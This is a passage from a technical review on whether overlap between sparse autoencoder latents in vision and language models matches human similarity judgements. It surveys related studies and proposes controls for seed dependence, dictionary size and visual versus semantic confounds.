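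Peterson and Griffiths describe the fit as similar to earlier results with whole activations but generally lower, which they attribute to the restriction to binary units and non-negative weights. For animals, weighted shared features explained 56% of the variance. The closest comparison is CaffeNet, another version of AlexNet, whose reweighted activations explained 69%. The real gap may be larger, because the 69% comes from held-out data and the 56% seems to come from the same ratings used to fit the weights. CaffeNet without reweighting explained 32%, well below the 56% for shared features, but the fitted weights probably explain most of that difference. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same network, and the table doesn't show how well an unweighted count of shared features would do.

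The 95% of units with zero weight may still be relevant to human judgement. AlexNet learned to recognise 1,000 classes, so many of its units presumably have little to do with any one category, such as furniture. The regression can also give all the weight to one of several units that carry the same information. But the Jaccard index counts every unit equally, and if a few hundred units can reproduce the ratings about as well as the network can, some of the others may be adding noise.

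Peterson and Griffiths also applied the procedure to word similarity ratings, using features that people had written down, such as "has wings". It explained 68% to 94% of the variance in their first group of 15 word categories, but only 3% to 35% in the second group of 17 datasets, which had far fewer features. The first group's results are weak evidence that human features are better than network units, because the regressions had far fewer ratings to fit. Each category in that group had roughly 20 to 30 items, which makes at most 435 pairs, and the regression for mammals gave weight to 84 features. The regression for the animal photographs gave weight to 122 units and had to fit 7,140 pairs, which is much harder.

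Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, tried a simpler kind of weighting, in which each feature is either kept or dropped. Their features were 512 feature maps in VGG16, each of which shows where a certain pattern occurs in the image. They switched off one map at a time and measured how much the network's correlation with human ratings fell. They then kept the set of maps that best matched the ratings on 80% of the image pairs. On the other 20%, this set predicted the ratings better than all 512 maps did. Choosing which features to compare therefore seems to matter at least as much as comparing features instead of whole activations.

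### Sparse dimensions fitted to networks

Researchers can also derive sparse dimensions from a network the same way they do from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, had VGG16 do the odd-one-out task. They gave it 20 million triplets from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and took the pair with the largest inner product as the most similar. They then fitted a sparse, non-negative embedding to these choices and another to 4.7 million human choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68. As in the original THINGS embedding, similarity is a weighted form of feature overlap.

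The similarities from the human and network embeddings had a correlation of 0.55. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to capture 95% of the shared structure, so the correlation doesn't come from just a few good matches. The closest pairs of human and network dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest matched less well.

The two sets of dimensions also differ in kind. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, rated each one as mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. Only six of the network's dimensions and five of the human ones were unclear. Even dimensions that look alike can cover different things. The network's "animal" dimension was low for some photographs of animals and high for things like cages and mesh, so a measure of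 overlap based on it would count a monkey and a wire cage as sharing a feature.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) fitted 50 dimensions to each of 162 vision networks and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Networks with more recurring dimensions better predicted human similarity judgements. This suggests that the features people rely on are often ones that many networks learn, whatever their architecture or training objective.

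However, dimensions found in only one network contributed about as much to that network's own similarities as the recurring ones did, and raters could find no clear meaning in 78% of the least common dimensions. Unweighted overlap would count rare and common dimensions equally. If latents behave like these dimensions, giving more weight to latents that also appear in other networks' dictionaries might improve the match with people without fitting anything to human judgements.

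*Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) presents a method that makes this kind of analysis possible for almost any similarity matrix, including one with missing entries. The method's dimensions explained a median of 88% of the variance in the original similarities across the more complete datasets. In simulations, it was better than ordinary representational similarity analysis at detecting whether a particular property, such as being alive, affects similarity. Ordinary analysis compares the property with the whole matrix, where other properties can obscure its effect, while this method compares it with the single dimension that fits it best. The paper applies the method to data including CLIP's activations and human ratings of animals, so researchers could use it to identify which features produce a match between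 a model's similarities and people's.

All three methods summarise the similarities between whole activations, so they aren't an alternative to them. If superposition makes two unrelated images look alike, the fitted dimensions will tend to reproduce that false similarity, whereas an SAE might filter it out. The correlation of 0.55 for VGG16 is therefore evidence that a sparse set of shared dimensions can match human judgement moderately well, but it doesn't show how well the overlap between SAE latents would match it.

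### A direct test in language models

The most direct test of overlap between sets of active latents comes from language models. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical items were of their category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Chen Shani and colleagues had already found that the whole activations of language models group such words into roughly the right categories but hardly reflect how typical they are. Bolik and colleagues asked whether latents would do better.

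Their procedure for the categories had four steps:

1. Put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and record the model's activations at the word itself.
2. Run the activations through an SAE and list every latent with a value above zero. If the model splits the word into several pieces, combine the lists.
3. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of words.
4. Sort the words into as many clusters as there are human categories, and measure the agreement between the two groupings with a score (adjusted mutual information) that is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance.

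They also did this with the cosine similarity of whole activations. The table gives each model's score at its best layer. Most models have several SAEs, which differ in dictionary size or in the number of latents active at once, so the table shows the highest and lowest scores among them.

| Language model | Whole activations | Overlap, best SAE | Overlap, worst SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
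| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Overlap scored lower than whole activations for 31 of the 35 SAEs. The 35 results aren't independent, since they come from eight models and one set of words, but they provide no evidence that latents recover human categories better than whole activations do.

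The size of the gap seems to depend on how many latents are active. All four exceptions are among the least sparse SAEs for Gemma, which are designed to have about 60 to 150 latents active at a time. The least sparse SAEs with the smaller dictionary averaged 0.449 across the five Gemma models, practically the same as the 0.447 for whole activations. SAEs with the same dictionary size but only about 10 to 20 active latents averaged 0.388. This might be because the Jaccard index is unstable for small sets. If two words have 15 latents each and share five, the index is 0.20, and sharing one more raises it to 0.25.

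To test typicality, Bolik and colleagues compared the signature of each category's name with those of its items, such as "bird" with "robin" and "penguin". They ranked the items by Jaccard index and correlated this ranking with the human ranking. The correlation was close to zero in most categories, across models, layers and types of SAE.

Whole activations also correlated weakly with typicality, so the weak correlations for overlap don't show that overlap captures typicality worse. Rankings from overlap usually agreed with those from whole activations at the same layer, though far from perfectly. The latents therefore seem to reproduce much of the model's similarity structure, including the parts that don't match human judgements.

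The test's use of the Jaccard index may explain some of the failure. Suppose "bird" has 30 active latents, all of which are also active for "robin" and "penguin". If "robin" has 60 active latents and "penguin" has 45 (invented figures), the index is 0.50 for the robin and 0.67 for the penguin. The penguin scores as the more typical bird only because the model represents it with fewer additional features. Tversky's ratio model could avoid this by giving less weight to features the item doesn't share with "bird". Rerunning the test with that model would show whether this changes the result.

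Signatures in language models carry some meaning. In a preliminary study, Bolik and colleagues grouped texts from a set of 30,000 short texts when their words shared many active latents. The groups often had a clear theme, such as political conferences or mathematical problems. This is consistent with the main result, because groups can make sense to a reader even if the similarities within and between them don't match human judgements.

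### Would the result hold for images?

Feature overlap has been found to sort things into categories about as well as whole activations do, or slightly worse, and this seems fairly likely to hold for vision too. An SAE for a vision network also computes its latents from the whole activations, so it would be surprising if similarity in feature overlap were unrelated to similarity in whole activations.

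But even a strong relationship between them leaves a lot open. If overlap has a correlation of a with whole-activation similarity, which in turn has a correlation of b with human similarity, then the correlation between overlap and human similarity must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.8 (an assumed figure) and b = 0.5 (roughly the figure for CLIP on THINGS), the correlation between feature overlap and human judgements could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. If the differences between overlap and whole-activation similarity were unrelated to human judgements, the correlation would be ab, or 0.40, slightly below the 0.5 for whole activations. If the SAE mostly removed interference, the correlation could be much higher. Only a direct comparison can show which is closer to the truth.

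The typicality result is less likely to carry over to vision networks. In the language models, whole activations hardly matched human typicality, so there was little for the latents to preserve or improve. Vision networks already match human judgements better, with even the older ones explaining 32% to 43% of the variance in similarity ratings for animals. Peterson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a vision network's activations reliably predicted typicality ratings for eight object categories.

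Class signatures in vision should also be less noisy. Bolik and colleagues used one sentence per word and counted every latent above zero. Adding an adjective before a noun changes many of the noun's active latents, so a signature taken from one sentence partly reflects that sentence's wording. With 50 photographs of corgis, a researcher can keep only the latents that are active in at least half of them, which excludes most latents that are active because of details peculiar to a single image.

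The human judgements differ too. Someone who rates how typical a robin is from the word alone has to rely on what they know about robins. In most of the image datasets, people see the same photographs as the network and respond partly to visible properties such as colour and shape. This gives a vision network a better chance of matching their judgements, though possibly for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

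### The missing test in vision

No published study appears to have correlated SAE feature overlap between image classes with human similarity judgements. One paper that comes close, *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025), compares the latents of several vision networks with brain scans of people looking at images, and reports high similarity between latents and small regions of the brain. But it concentrates on the best match for each region, and with so many latents, some will match well by chance. A latent that responds to the same images as a brain region also may not reflect which images people judge similar.

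The most closely related behavioural study is *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026). It uses SAE latents from CLIP to create learning tasks. In each task, a small transformer sees a sequence of images and must learn which ones activate a certain latent, such as one for fabric items or small animals. It receives the correct answer after each image. The transformer first applies a linear transformation to activations from a vision network, and training on 7,251 such tasks adjusts this transformation.

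Demircan and colleagues then compared images by the cosine similarity of their transformed activations. For all four vision networks tested, these similarities predicted human choices on THINGS better than the original activations did. They also did better on the Levels triplets in every comparison except CLIP on triplets from a single class, where the result was unclear. The training used no human similarity judgements, so the improvement suggests that the latents group images in ways that are relevant to people.

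When the researchers built the tasks from CLIP's neurons instead of its latents, the match with human similarity judgements was worse. This suggests that latents are closer to human features than neurons are, but there were only 768 neuron tasks, and the greater number and variety of latent tasks could explain some of the difference. The latents also weren't sufficient by themselves, since a model that learned the same tasks without having to work out each one from examples usually matched people less well. Because the study compares images by cosine similarity, it doesn't show whether images that share more latents seem more alike to people.

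A first version of the missing study wouldn't need new human data, because the five sets of photographs that Peterson and Griffiths used already have ratings for every pair. A researcher could run these photographs through a current network such as DINOv2 or CLIP, encode the activations with an existing SAE, and compute the Jaccard index for each pair. It would take very little time to correlate the human ratings with the index and, separately, with the cosine similarity of whole activations at the same layer.

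That would test overlap between single images. Testing overlap between classes would require human judgements for many closely related classes. ImageNet's 120 or so dog breeds would be suitable, since they make about as many pairs as one of those sets. Peterson and colleagues paid two cents for every four ratings in 2016, so their 71,400 ratings cost about $360. Participants should be paid much more now, but the study would still be small. Each rating should use a different photograph of the breed where possible, so that the average doesn't depend on one unusual dog.

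The study would also need some controls to make the comparison between overlap and whole activations a fair one:

- **Equal treatment of weights.** Fitting weights to human ratings improved the older networks so much that it would be misleading to compare weighted overlap with unweighted cosine similarity. The researcher should report both measures with and without fitted weights.
- **Held-out classes.** A dictionary of 12,288 latents gives a regression far more to work with than DINOv2's 1,536 neurons, so it could fit the ratings better without having better features. Fitting the weights on 100 breeds and testing them on the 190 pairs among the other 20 would help to detect this.
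- **A neuron baseline.** The researcher should also compute the Jaccard index from each image's most active neurons, keeping as many neurons as there are active latents. If this does just as well, the benefit comes from using short lists rather than from the SAE.
- **Results within categories.** If the study also covers other kinds of thing, the researcher should report the correlation among dogs separately, with its own noise ceiling.

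To test whether overlap does better, the researcher could resample the breeds many times, with replacement, and compute the difference between the two correlations each time. Resampling individual pairs wouldn't work, because pairs that share a breed aren't independent. The researcher could also check whether adding overlap to whole-activation similarity improves the prediction of held-out ratings, since overlap could have the lower correlation and still contain information that whole-activation similarity doesn't.

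Even if overlap in SAE latents predicted human judgements only as well as cosine similarity, it could still be more useful for explaining them. Researchers can check a list of 22 shared latents one by one to see what corgis and collies have in common, whereas a cosine similarity of 0.7 doesn't show this.

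## How far the result depends on the sparse autoencoder

Suppose corgis and collies share 25 latents in one dictionary. This overlap is a property of the vision network only if a second SAE, trained on the same activations, would show a similar overlap. The researcher chooses the number of latents, the sparsity rule and the random starting point, and none of these choices changes the network. Olson and colleagues trained one SAE per layer of DINOv2, so their 90 latents that match WordNet categories at layer 36 come from a single dictionary.

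### Dictionary size

When a dictionary has room for more latents, a general latent often splits into several specific ones. This can change the overlap between two classes a lot, as an invented example shows:

| Dictionary | Corgi signature | Husky signature | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | dog, pointed ears, fur, short legs | dog, pointed ears, fur, face mask | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Larger | corgi, corgi ears, fur, short legs | husky, husky ears, fur, face mask | 1/7 = 0.14 |

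The "dog" and "pointed ears" latents have split by breed, so the two dogs now share only fur, although the network is the same.

If all latents split at the same rate, every overlap would fall and the ranking of pairs might not change. But an SAE probably gains more from splitting latents for things that are common in its training data, such as ImageNet's many dog breeds. If the dog latents split and the woodwind latents didn't, the overlap between corgi and husky would fall to 0.14 while the overlap between oboe and bassoon stayed at 0.6. The network would then score worse against human judgements because of a choice the researcher made about the SAE.

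Larger SAEs can also merge features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because activating one latent per object instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. A blue square and a blue circle would then have no latents in common, whereas in the small SAE they share one of the three they use between them.

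Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and they argue that SAE latents do not form such a set. They tested completeness by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, mostly on the language model GPT-2. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse because they duplicated latents the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first, and this second SAE often broke a latent into sensible parts. For example, a latent for Einstein decomposed into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

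A larger dictionary can therefore raise an overlap as well as lower it. If it finds a feature shared by both dogs that the smaller one missed, the index in the example goes from 3/5 to 4/6. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for many purposes but risky here, because a researcher who picks the size that best matches human similarity judgements has partly fitted the dictionary to the human data.

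In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) recommend moderate dictionary sizes, based on experiments with vision models. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on CLIP and DINOv2 and matched small groups of latents to attributes that people had labelled in bird photographs. They then used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as a plain breast to a spotted one. With TopK SAEs on CLIP, larger dictionaries gave better matches up to 2,048 latents, but the matched latents became much worse at responding to the edits. The best size varied with the type of SAE and was often larger for photographs of complex scenes than for birds.

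One possible remedy for splitting is to give partial credit for latents with similar directions, since "corgi ears" and "husky ears" probably point in nearly the same direction. Taken all the way, however, this undoes the reason for using an SAE. If z₁ and z₂ are the latent values for two images and D holds the latent directions, counting every pair of latents in proportion to the similarity of their directions gives

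z₁ᵀDᵀDz₂ = (Dz₁) · (Dz₂)

which is the inner product of the two reconstructed activations (leaving out the constant c). That is nearly the same as comparing whole activations, with the interference included. A compromise would be to merge only latents whose directions have a cosine above some high threshold, such as 0.7, before counting.

### Absorption

Splitting removes the general latent, while absorption leaves it in the dictionary but stops it from firing for some of the things it should cover. Absorption is a problem for overlap studies because it can affect one class without affecting similar ones. If a "corgi" latent absorbs the "dog" latent, corgis no longer share the "dog" latent with other breeds, while huskies and collies still share it with each other. Corgis would then look like unusual dogs for reasons unrelated to the network. A researcher can look for absorption by checking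 whether a latent that fires for nearly every breed fails to fire for one or two, and whether those breeds have a strong latent of their own.

### Different random starts

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starts lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize the overall similarity of their directions, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. By this test, 42% of latents were shared, and 30% were for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. With nine random starts on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical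 SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Agreement fell when the SAEs had more latents, or more latents active at a time, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred.

SAEs trained on vision networks also vary with the random start. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random start, and found an average cosine of about 0.5 between matched latents. The average would be the same if every latent had a match with a cosine of about 0.5, so it can't establish their interpretation that, as a first approximation, half the concepts recur and half are new.

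Two latents can also point in the same direction but fire on different parts of an image, which matters here because signatures depend on when latents fire. Li (2026) used a stricter test in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer of a vision network, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching latent from another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. The test covered three settings, each with five SAEs and 2,560 pairs.

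At layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed with a dictionary of 3,072 latents, and 41% passed with twice as many, the setting Li used to develop the test. This fits the finding from language models that larger dictionaries agree less. The share was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2 and 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP (a network trained on images and text, like CLIP). No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so a pass is very unlikely to be luck. However, the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 photographs, and more data might improve the agreement.

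Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, which should work if the second SAE had merely split the feature. This raised the number of passes at layer 6 only from 304 to 345.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions. Individually they differed between runs, but as a group they covered much the same part of activation space every time. Li's result suggests that this is only limited reassurance for overlap studies, because two sets of latents can cover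 the same region and still fire on different images.

These studies compare latents, whereas an overlap study compares classes, so it is not obvious what their results imply for overlap. In the earlier invented example, corgis and collies have 40 latents each and share 25, so their Jaccard index is 0.45. If a second SAE replaced all 15 of each breed's unshared latents with 15 different ones, many latents would fail to recur, but the index would still be 0.45. The overlaps could therefore be much more stable than the latents. They could also be less stable if many latents fire on close to half of a class's photographs, because small changes would then move those latents across the cut-off.

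The direct test is simple. A researcher can compute the similarity matrix separately for each SAE and correlate the matrices with each other. If the correlation between two of them is r, and the differences between runs are independent noise unrelated to human judgements, then

correlation of one SAE's overlaps with human similarity = √r × (correlation after averaging over many SAEs)

If r = 0.64 and the correlation is 0.50 after averaging over many SAEs, a single SAE would give a correlation of about 0.40. Averaging the matrices of five SAEs would raise this to about 0.47. A study that used one SAE might therefore find that overlap does worse than whole activations purely because of the noise in that SAE's matrix.

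### Latents that disappear when something is added

A TopK SAE allows every image the same number of active latents, so a new latent can become active only if another drops out. Suppose k is 4 and a corgi on a plain background activates "dog", "fur", "pointed ears" and "short legs". If the photograph also contains a bicycle and a fence, latents for these could replace "pointed ears" and "short legs". The corgi's Jaccard index with the husky from the first example would then fall from 0.6 to 2/6, or 0.33. If the SAE could add the two new latents without removing any, the index would be 3/7, or 0.43. Building the signature from many photographs reduces the problem, unless most photographs of the class are cluttered.

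Bolik and colleagues, whose test of human categories in language models came up earlier, found that latents disappear even without a fixed limit. They took 200 nouns and added up to five compatible adjectives to each, one at a time. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents were a simple list of properties, the word "shovel" should keep its latents and perhaps gain some for "yellow". They measured the lost-latent rate:

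R = (latents active for the plain noun but not after adding adjectives) / (latents active for the plain noun)

They always read the latents at the noun itself. The loss rate was typically between 20% and 60%, and was generally higher in deeper layers. It also rose with the number of adjectives, although the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

If "shovel" activates 40 latents, and "yellow shovel" loses 40% of them but activates 16 new ones, the two share 24 of 56 latents, a Jaccard index of 0.43. That is slightly lower than the 0.45 for corgis and collies in the invented example, although people wouldn't judge a shovel and a yellow shovel to be less alike than two breeds of dog.

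Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations for the lost latents. Fixed sparsity can't be the main one, since the Gemma SAEs don't fix sparsity. Absorption probably isn't either, because those SAEs use a nested (Matryoshka) design meant to reduce it, and they lost latents much as other types did. Interference between directions could explain some of the loss, but adding random latent directions to the activations didn't reproduce the way the real losses grew with depth.

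Many of the lost latents had been active at the same word in earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of these had scores near zero at the noun rather than clearly negative ones, so they had mostly faded rather than been suppressed. In Mistral 7B, nearly all had clearly negative scores. A measure that uses activation strength should be less sensitive to their loss if the lost latents were weak to begin with, but a near-zero score after the change doesn't show how strong they were before it.

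Alternatively, the SAE's output may reflect a real change in the network's activations. A language model's activations at "shovel" depend on the words before it, and it may be useful to represent a bare noun differently from one at the end of a description. In a vision network, the class token likewise depends on the whole picture. Whether the change is real or comes from the SAE, context can remove features from a thing's signature as well as add them.

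The same researchers showed that SAEs can behave like a simple list when activations are sums of independent features. They built artificial activations from up to 100 known features in 50 dimensions, each present at random 20% of the time. After training ReLU SAEs on these, they compared the latents active for a pair of features with the combined latents for each feature alone. The Jaccard index between the two sets was mostly between 0.8 and 1. Sufficiently wide SAEs also did well with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Photographs are a harder case because features such as a dog's muzzle, paws and fur nearly always appear together.

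### SAEs designed to be more stable

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs to reduce seed dependence. Each latent direction in an archetypal SAE must be a weighted average of real activations, whereas those in an ordinary SAE can point anywhere. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. Fel and colleagues report that the resulting dictionaries agree much better between runs and reconstruct activations about as well as those of ordinary SAEs.

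Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, make a fairly convincing case that most of this agreement comes from the directions the SAEs start with. The archetypal SAEs all started with the same directions, computed from the data by a clustering algorithm, while the ordinary SAEs each started with different random ones. On DINOv2, the distance between dictionaries, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.43 for ordinary SAEs and 0.24 for archetypal ones. It was only 0.07 when ordinary SAEs were given the shared starting directions. In a language model, where both types started from different random directions, the archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than the ordinary ones. The DINOv2 test used only photographs of rabbits, so the archetypal constraint might still help in other settings.

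Training sparse autoencoders from the same starting point makes an overlap figure easier to reproduce. But the figure still depends on that starting point, and comparing these runs won't reveal this dependence, so their agreement is poor evidence that the latents reflect the network.

Hierarchical SAEs have better evidence behind them. These learn to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity at once. Gerasimov and colleagues compared one with other types on GPT-2, using 16,384 latents in each:

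| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

In one layer of one language model, the hierarchical SAE's latents recur much more consistently between runs, with a small loss in reconstruction. The table doesn't show whether these latents persist when the context changes, and the lost latents in the nested Gemma SAEs suggest that a hierarchical design doesn't guarantee this.

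In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised classifier together. At each training step, the SAE encodes one network's activations and has to reconstruct all three networks' activations from the same latents. Latent 500 therefore stands for roughly the same thing in each network, and a researcher could check whether corgis and huskies share it in all three. The training forces latents to line up between networks, but this doesn't imply that a second training run would find the same dictionary.

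Other fixes are simpler. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction, and reports better agreement between runs for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that recurred most often. After brief training, the resulting SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Pooling seems the most useful of these fixes for overlap studies, because it selects latents that recur across independent runs, but someone would need to repeat it on a vision network.

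### Checks an overlap study should report

A study that compares feature overlap with human similarity should report at least the following:

- Results from several random starts, ideally five or more. The starts must really differ, including the initial decoder directions. The study should give the correlation between the similarity matrices as well as each one's correlation with the human data.
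- Results from several dictionary sizes, such as 3,000, 12,000 and 48,000 latents. If the match with people holds at only one size, it probably says more about the dictionary than about the network. A researcher who wants to pick the best size should do so on one set of classes and test it on another.
- Both binary and weighted overlap. The Jaccard index treats a latent that drops just below the cut-off as gone, while the weighted version barely changes. If the two disagree, many latents are probably close to the cut-off. Neither corrects for splitting, so it is worth repeating the count after merging latents with very similar directions.
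- The same analysis on an untrained network, with a new SAE trained on its activations. Similar photographs will produce somewhat similar activations even in a network with random weights, so some overlap between related classes is to be expected. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks is evidence of something the network learned.

The analysis needs an untrained network as a control, because SAE latents from such a network can look convincing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents recurred between runs, yet an automatic method could still write descriptions of some latents that predicted well when they would fire. Klotz and colleagues ran a related control, leaving the SAE untrained instead of the network, and found that its latents matched human attributes better as the dictionary grew, because there were more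 latents to choose from. The controls therefore need to use the same dictionary sizes as the main analysis.

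## Whether shared features are semantic or merely visual

Even an overlap that recurs across SAEs and follows human ratings could come from colour and outline alone. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026), a short paper on switching off parts of a network to save computation, reports a latent overlap of about 0.38 between bowls and plates and 0.39 between beavers and squirrels, with almost none between unrelated classes. It presents this as evidence that the latents encode meaning. But bowls and plates are both round dishes usually found on tables, so latents representing category, shape or setting could all produce much the same overlap.

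Two classes can share features for at least four reasons:

- They are the same kind of thing.
- They look alike.
- They appear in the same scenes, so their photographs have similar backgrounds.
- The network has trouble telling them apart, and so hasn't learned many features that only one of them has.

Classes that look alike are often hard to tell apart, but a network's errors also depend on its size and training. A better network can distinguish two classes that a weaker one confuses, even though the classes look just as similar.

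### Hard cases

The useful pairs are those where some of these reasons apply and others don't. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and confusability is missing because it depends on the network.

| Pair | Same kind of thing | Look alike | Appear in the same scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich and hummingbird | Yes | Not much | No |
| Orange and basketball | No | Yes | No |
| Coral reef and rock beauty (a reef fish) | No | Not much | Yes |
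| Shark and dolphin | Loosely | Yes | Yes |

If an orange shares more latents with a basketball than with a banana, the overlap mostly reflects shape and colour. People judging the three names would presumably pair the orange with the banana, although some people judging photographs might pair it with the basketball.

Feature overlap between sharks and dolphins is harder to interpret. The smallest WordNet category that contains both is vertebrates, which also includes hummingbirds. But most people think of both as large, fast sea animals, and would probably say a dolphin is more like a shark than a cow. High overlap would therefore match people's judgements but not WordNet. The shared features might also respond only to fins and blue water, so overlap on this pair alone can't establish whether they are semantic or visual.

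The coral reef case comes from Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski's *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025). They compared classes by the last-layer weights a classifier uses to score each one, linked the most similar classes, and looked up the smallest WordNet category containing each linked pair. For an EfficientNet classifier, this method linked the coral reef to the rock beauty, although the smallest category they share is "object", three levels from the top of the hierarchy.

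To find out why, Filus and colleagues looked for the photographs of each class that best and least fitted the other class's weights. The worst fits were a reef seen from a distance and a fish out of water, which suggests that the link depends on the underwater scene. They explain other odd links in the same way:

- Boletes (a kind of mushroom) and coral reefs both grow in clusters that look similar.
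- Toucans and green mambas both have green markings and live in similar places.
- Robins and stages may share a background of sky, and some musical instruments resemble the branches that robins sit on.

These explanations are guesses based on a few photographs, and the one about robins seems a stretch.

Most of the links were more sensible. When classes weren't grouped beforehand, the smallest shared category was on average 7.1 to 7.6 levels deep for the eight classifiers, compared with about 8.5 for links based on WordNet's own similarities. DINOv2 scored 7.7 and CLIP scored 7.8, though these figures aren't strictly comparable with the classifiers' because the researchers compared features instead of classifier weights. If DINOv2, which was trained only on images, agrees with WordNet about as well as CLIP does, then agreement with WordNet is weak evidence that shared features represent anything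 beyond appearance.

### Classes the network confuses

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied the directions that small image classifiers use for each class. They forced these directions to overlap by placing a narrow layer just before the classification step. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, arrived at similar arrangements from different random starts. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same classes are hard for each network to distinguish, so their directions end up close together.

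They tested this with a network already trained on millions of ImageNet photographs. After further training on CIFAR-10, it classified nearly every image correctly. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. In two dimensions, for example, ten equally spaced directions are 36 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.81 whether they are cat and dog or cat and ship.

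Cats and dogs remain as similar in appearance and in kind after a network stops confusing them, so similarity in the last layer can reflect little besides the network's errors. But the pretrained network had also seen far more images, so accuracy may not be the only reason the arrangement of its class directions changed. The result also concerns class directions in the last layer, and earlier layers presumably still have features for fur that cats and dogs share, so overlap is safer to measure there.

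*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) followed six classifiers through training on 100 ImageNet classes. The similarities between class weights moved closer to WordNet's mostly in the first 25 or so passes through the data, while accuracy kept improving for much longer. Agreement with WordNet then fell slightly as the networks pushed the most similar classes apart. The networks also came to confuse mainly classes that were close in both the weights and WordNet.

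Errors, learned similarity and WordNet similarity are correlated in a trained network, so a single snapshot can't show which of them explains an overlap. Comparing snapshots from different stages of training could help. If the overlap between corgis and collies fell as the network stopped confusing them, some of the earlier overlap was probably due to confusability.

### What the training task changes

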